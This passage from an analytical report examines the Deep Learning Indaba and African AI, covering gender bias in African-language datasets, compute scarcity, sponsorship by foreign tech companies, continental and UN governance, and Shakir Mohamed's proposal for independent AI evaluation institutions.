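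Another experiment tested what language models learn from such text by training them further on NLLB and having them fill in missing words in 376 sentences per language. In Amharic, the extra training cut one model's wrong answers from 19.7% to 10.5%. But it also raised the share of masculine answers by 12 percentage points in Amharic and 17.6 in Afan Oromo, even where the sentence required a feminine word. In Tigrinya, masculine answers to feminine sentences instead fell by almost 34 points, and three languages are too few to explain the difference.

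Larger datasets were not necessarily of higher quality. The team read about 300 of NLLB's Afan Oromo sentences and found that more than 40% were not in Afan Oromo. Harmful depictions of women were more prominent in the language with the most data.

Bias in MAFAND, the news translation dataset that Adelani and others built with Masakhane, is awkward for the founders' argument. Only 7.7% of the names in its Amharic text were women's, the lowest share of all. One group of words that tended to occur together included "hot girls", "university campus" and "for rich people". African researchers built the dataset, but it was still biased, probably because of the news articles they used. The researchers who found the bias were also mostly African, native speakers who had set out to look for it. Having Africans on the team seems to help detect bias, but preventing it takes a deliberate check before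 the data is used.

Nigatu and colleagues did not test whether translation systems trained on these datasets treat women worse. The earlier study with translated sentences found strong bias against women in Meta's NLLB model, so a link between the datasets and biased translation is likely. The wider project also produced Yeswa Stories, a dataset centred on African women's own accounts of their lives, which could fill some of the gaps in the other datasets.

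### What sovereignty meant in Lagos

A team in Addis Ababa that wants to study Amharic at scale still has to start with data Meta collected. The theme of the Lagos gathering, "sovereign intelligence", was a response to that kind of dependence. Nigatu reports from the workshop there that current efforts mainly aim at sovereignty over data. Participants wanted sovereignty to cover the whole chain of production, including computers, cloud storage, research, policy, funding and a direct economic return to local people.

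In *Take the Train*, Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) built an online map of African computing systems that can handle serious AI work, with data up to September 2025. They describe most of the continent as a "compute desert", where public cloud computing is scarce, while the big foreign providers have concentrated their data centres in South Africa.

Researchers elsewhere can rent processors abroad if they can pay for them. Cloud companies generally want an international bank card, but only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, and few providers accept mobile money. Prices are in dollars, so the cost rises whenever the Nigerian naira or Ghanaian cedi falls. In Africa, signals to and from the Amazon and Microsoft clouds typically take 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The delay slows live speech services but hardly matters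 for training a model. Both need electricity, and fewer than half of Africans have a reliable grid connection.

A country could own every recording of its languages and still have to send them abroad for processing. Owning the whole chain, from data to chips, isn't realistic, since the American company Nvidia had about 94% of the market for AI chips in early 2025. Manouan and colleagues recommend a mix of local machines and rented cloud services. African governments would still have to decide which parts they most need to control.

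Data may be less scarce than it looks. At the workshop, Chris Emezue presented the African AI Atlas, whose search beyond the usual repositories, such as Hugging Face, uncovered 7.5 times more data. Nigatu blames the omission on Western quality standards, which exclude much of what Africans produce in everyday life. Abdulmumin (2026) describes one possible source in *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection*. A single media organisation in Kano, northern Nigeria, holds more than 16 terabytes of material from five years, and over 800 licensed organisations produce content in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin and other languages.

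The multiple of 7.5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts datasets, words or hours of speech. Broadcasters would also have to agree to share their archives, and Nigatu's own study shows the risk of collecting text just for volume. Still, a Hausa radio archive is at least likely to be in Hausa, while much of NLLB's Afan Oromo data does not seem to be in Afan Oromo.

Participants also disagreed about how quickly African AI should grow. Some pointed to China and India, which seemed to have escaped their colonial past's influence on technology with the help of heavy government investment. Others asked for patience, so that communities could shape the work and build their own values into it. Panellists added that some of the Asian projects had harmed people and the environment. A drawback of slow growth is that Africans will keep using foreign systems in the meantime.

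The workshop's main question was what makes African AI African. Possible answers include who does the work, its languages and its location, but Nigatu was more interested in whether it follows African values. Participants suggested relationality, cultural expression and communalism. Birhane (2024), in *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans*, had earlier told the Indaba community to seek guidance from pan-African thinkers such as Kwame Nkrumah, Steve Biko and Sylvia Tamale.

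Nigatu concludes that current work does not always engage with such values, and calls merely adding African languages to a large data collection "borderline theatrical". That seems fair, but three broad values from one workshop can't represent a continent, and people elsewhere hold them too. The Addis Ababa project, which paid the students, trained them and named them as authors, shows more clearly what these values might require in practice.

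### Foreign companies' money and staff

Some people at the workshop wanted African businesses and investors to replace the West as the main source of funding. That would be a large change for the Indaba, whose donors include several of the biggest American technology companies. Two of its five trustees, Mohamed and Paquet, were working at DeepMind when they helped found it.

The worry applies even if no sponsor has ever censored a session, because a sponsor can benefit when students learn on its tools and meet its recruiters. Google Research lists company staff as advisers to several workshops in Lagos, including TrustAI. Its list of events also includes "Whose Intelligence?", a session on building AI agents in Africa without depending on the leading foreign models. In another session, participants learned to redesign proteins using Google's coding service.

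In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed and colleagues similarly wrote that international organisations helping developing countries with AI policy are still part of the metropole and need to keep examining their own position. This criticism seems to apply to the Indaba too, since it is a charity with founders and sponsors from DeepMind.

The organisers have responded by spreading funding across donors, so that none supplies as much as 15% of the budget. The Deep Learning Indaba describes its funders as a diverse group of large technology companies, smaller firms, philanthropies and startups. This protects it against losing or displeasing any one of them. But the limit does not apply to foreign technology companies as a group, and the charity has not published their combined share.

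The organisers can also point to the critics they have given a platform. Birhane was chair of the awards programme when she warned that the benefits of AI may never come and that African communities tend to suffer most when it fails. In Lagos, the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote on how a few powerful organisations increasingly shape AI (Rabothata, 2026, *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection*). The 2025 donors included DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

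Company money has not kept criticism out of the programme. The Indaba has not released the figures that would show whether it could manage without that money. African companies are on the donor list, but without the amounts, readers cannot tell whether they pay for a third of the budget or a hundredth.

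## African voices in AI governance

A few days before the 2024 gathering, siobhan's *The drum beat that calls us to Dakar* (2024), a post on the Indaba's blog, asked how the Indaba was "uniquely positioned to shape" the global discussion of AI. As a charity, the Indaba has no formal part in AI governance, the laws, strategies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. It could still influence governance by bringing officials and researchers together, by publishing proposals, or through people who go on to advise governments. There is plenty of evidence that officials attend its events, but much less that any policy changed as a result.

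### Officials at the gatherings

The Kigali gathering in August 2025 included a panel on AI policy. The speakers were Marivate; Jane Munga, who studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank; Barbara Glover of the African Union's development agency; and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, sent a message.

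Mataboge has reason to take an interest in the Indaba. At another event in 2025, according to the African Union, she named poor digital infrastructure, a skills gap, a lack of good datasets and a shortage of money as obstacles to the wider use of AI. The Indaba and the communities around it work directly on skills and datasets. But a message to a conference doesn't commit the African Union to anything, and the Indaba did not mention the panel when it listed evidence of its influence for that year. In a piece posted in December 2025, Marivate wrote that the Indaba had met in Kigali "collaborating with policy makers", but gave no examples.

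Other organisations also meet at the Indaba. The Canadian High Commission, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry held a roundtable on its sidelines. According to IDRC's *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships* (2025), the event presented African researchers and projects supported by a five-year programme that IDRC runs with the British ministry. Both bodies also donated to the Indaba that year. These officials were presenting work they had funded, which is different from a regulator asking researchers for advice.

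The Indaba took a more direct part in the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, where it hosted a breakfast roundtable with Marivate and Partnership on AI, a non-profit on whose board he sits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025) reports that the guests welcomed plans for data centres and open data, and wanted local researchers and civil society to have a say in carrying them out.

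Governments also unveiled the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the summit, which included a proposed $60 billion fund and an African scientific panel on AI. Since the breakfast guests were responding to announcements, their discussion probably had little effect on the declaration. It may have influenced what followed more, depending on whether the new bodies gave researchers a role.

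The programme of a separate symposium, *Responsible AI*, listed Dignum and the Indaba co-founder Benjamin Rosman as speakers. It set aside 15 minutes to agree on a plan for collaboration between African grassroots researchers and the international AI community.

### The claim about Senegal

In its 2024 report, the Deep Learning Indaba claimed that its work had "advanced the national agenda in Senegal", the host country. It described the timing of the Dakar gathering as significant because the government had "recently validated and begun implementing" its national AI strategy. The gathering therefore can't have led to the strategy's adoption.

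The Dakar conference could have helped with what came next by training Senegalese students or introducing officials to researchers they later worked with. The Indaba lists the claim under talent, so it may have meant little more than that. But its account of the week does not name a minister who made a commitment, or a programme that began or changed because of the event. The evidence supports only the conclusion that hosting a large AI conference was good publicity for an existing agenda.

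Local groups are more likely to have influenced the strategy. The Indaba describes Senegal's IndabaX community as one of its most active, and the country also has GalsenAI and other organisations whose members are there all year. If the government consulted any of them while writing the strategy, the wider network might deserve some credit, although the Indaba doesn't make that argument.

### The African Union's strategy

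According to Africa Briefing, the African Union's Executive Council adopted a Continental AI Strategy at its 45th ordinary session in Accra in 2024. This was about two months before the Dakar gathering. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and aims mainly to secure the benefits of AI, build African capabilities, reduce risks, attract investment and encourage cooperation. It is not a law. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center* says it "encourages" member states to develop their own national strategies.

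By late 2026, some of the continental institutions existed. iAfrica reports that Smart Africa, a non-profit, set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 to pool resources. The $60 billion fund is supposed to pay for training, startups and infrastructure, including 12,000 Nvidia processors for centres in Morocco and the continent's four biggest economies. However, according to African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025), many governments lack the money, infrastructure and coordination to carry out their plans.

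National rules don't always follow continental ones. When Kenya's data protection regulator drafted guidance on AI, it cited only national laws. CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, objected that this risked inconsistent regulation, and pointed to the continental strategy and two other African Union agreements on data that the regulator could have used.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* that South Africa's draft national AI policy collapsed and that the new draft has slipped to March 2027. The title is a quote from the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, so bad references seem to have been at least part of the problem. Five of the Indaba's eight original organisers were working at South African institutions in 2017, and the country has many more machine learning researchers now, so it should not have been difficult to find someone to check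 the bibliography. The failure suggests that a country can have a strong research community and a ministry that makes little use of it.

Africans also disagree about how far the continent should act as one. Priya Vora, head of the Digital Impact Alliance, told iAfrica that there was "a real desire to act as a single digital marketplace", partly out of wariness about depending on China and the United States. A common market would give African governments more bargaining power with foreign companies, but they also compete with one another for the investment that would make their countries AI hubs.

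African countries also start from very different positions. Mataboge said that more than 83% of funding for African AI startups in the first quarter of 2025 went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. A small country could reasonably ask what it would gain from a common policy if the startups and most of the processors went to the largest economies.

Researchers also disagree about priorities, and in Lagos they argued over whether growth should be fast or slow. Nigatu concluded from the workshop there that companies, governments and international bodies need to coordinate investment and governance, with local communities actively involved. A continental policy could set shared rules on data and let each country decide how quickly to grow, which would be much easier than settling both questions for the whole continent.

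The Indaba does not list the continental strategy among its results in the influence section of its 2025 report.

### Marivate and the UN panel

Marivate's place on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest case of someone from the Indaba in an official advisory role. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates and would serve for three years in a personal capacity.

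The only evidence the Deep Learning Indaba gives for 2025 that African perspectives are shaping discussions of AI is Marivate's appointment to the panel. It describes him as a co-founder and trustee, but he had left the board two months before the General Assembly voted. Panel members also don't represent the organisations they come from.

Marivate has many other qualifications. He directs the University of Pretoria's institute for data science and AI and holds a research chair, according to the university's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate appointed to UN Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). He also co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African company, and the Masakhane Research Foundation. SAnews' *Government congratulates Prof Marivate* (2026) reports that the South African government welcomed his selection. Helping to found the Indaba must have raised his standing, but nobody can say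 whether the UN would have chosen him without it.

The panel assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, and governments decide what to do with it. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel concluded that safeguards were struggling to keep up with AI's capabilities. According to allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026), it also warned that the chance to establish effective global governance might not last long. As a member, Marivate, who has built African-language systems, can question the evidence before it reaches governments. Because the panel has 40 members, though, outsiders will find it hard to tell what any one of them changed.

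### Visas and conferences

Scientists usually join bodies like this after building an international reputation, which in machine learning depends heavily on conferences. MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa* reports that visa problems have made it hard for African scientists to attend some of the largest AI events in the United States and Canada. The field moves so quickly that researchers who repeatedly miss these conferences can fall behind. The founders' count of African papers at NIPS did not measure this problem, since an author can have a paper accepted and still be unable to attend.

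ICLR, another of the field's main conferences, planned to meet in Addis Ababa in 2020 but moved online because of the pandemic. It first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali, which made attendance easier for many Africans that year. The visa problem returned with the next edition, which was in Vienna.

The Indaba is a more regular alternative because it always meets in Africa, but Africans often need visas for one another's countries. In 2025 the Indaba also ran a virtual programme. iAfrikan (2025) describes people joining from Lagos, Nairobi, Kinshasa and Accra without the usual obstacles of visas and travel costs. They could follow the talks, but meeting a future co-author or an official looking for advice is much harder over video.

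### Mohamed's proposal for independent testing

Mohamed made the most specific governance proposal to come from an Indaba founder when he gave Wits University's annual lecture in memory of Barry Dwolatzky, an engineering professor. He was speaking in his own name. The university's account of the lecture, *Trust ís the technology* (September 2026), summarises his argument that Africa can contribute trust to AI and need not wait to receive it from elsewhere.

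Mohamed asked the audience to imagine an engineering graduate in 2046. In one future, she relies on advanced AI from abroad and has no real way to question whether it suits her country. In the other, local people help shape the technology, and their objections can change it. The machines are about equally good in both futures, but only in the second do people still have the power to decide.

He said that no independent institution in Africa evaluates the AI systems in use in its schools, clinics, courts and weather services. He proposed three bodies to fill the gap:

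- an **evaluation institute**, which would test systems under local conditions and publish the results;
- a **national observatory**, which would record where and when organisations deploy AI systems;
- a **public-interest laboratory**, which would build AI itself, because "you cannot evaluate what you cannot make".

The institute has the strongest case. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool needs to know whether the tool works on its patients and in their languages, and the seller has an interest in the answer. Mohamed, a director of research at Google DeepMind, said he thought the institute had to exist outside companies that build AI systems precisely because he worked for one. He recommended Wits as the best place for it.

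Putting the institute in a university would not be enough to make it independent. If Google or another developer paid most of its costs, the institute would have a reason to judge that company's products leniently. It would also need access to the systems it tested, which companies could refuse unless a law or a purchasing contract required it. The observatory needs similar powers, because organisations that use AI badly are unlikely to volunteer to be listed publicly.

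Mohamed's reason for the laboratory is less convincing. Drug regulators judge medicines they could not manufacture, and an evaluator can discover that a system misreads Zulu without knowing how to train one. The laboratory would still be useful, because engineers who have built models have a better idea of where models are likely to fail. But it would probably cost the most, and it would create a conflict of interest if the institute had to test the laboratory's own systems.

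Others have had related ideas. A panel at the 2025 summit in Kigali discussed an African AI Safety Institute. On 13 September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa called on the BRICS countries to set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026). There is no sign that he was responding to Mohamed, but he leads the country where Mohamed wants to build his institute.

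At the lecture, Wits announced a research chair in Dwolatzky's name, linked to its AI institute, which Rosman directs. The chair could supply some of the expertise, but it would carry no duty to audit the AI systems that hospitals and courts use. South Africa's new draft policy is a more practical route, because it could require public bodies to report the AI systems they deploy. Wits has confirmed that it will host the 2027 Indaba, so the organisation could take up the proposal in its own name.

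### How the Indaba plans to measure its influence

The Indaba first made influence a formal aim in its 2025 report, saying it was "formalising that voice for the first time". The report did not name any policy brief of the Indaba's own. It cited continued engagement from global organisations and a rise in applications as evidence that the Indaba was a trusted voice, but interest in attending is not evidence of influence on government.

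The Indaba now plans to count its publications, policy briefs and speaking invitations, along with citations of its views and cases of Africans taking part in major governance processes. A survey of IndabaX organisers will also cover dialogue with national bodies. Citations in official documents would be fairly good evidence of the Indaba's influence, but the number of Africans on panels could rise for many unrelated reasons, as Marivate's appointment shows.

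The Indaba says its activities and measurement are "most nascent" in the area of influence. In 2026 it intended to start collecting insights from its community systematically, to trace how members' experience feeds into its own conclusions and then into what it calls "ecosystem learning". This would not trace effects on government decisions. To show influence on policy, the Indaba would have to make a specific recommendation, for example on South Africa's new draft, and then check whether the government adopted it and why.
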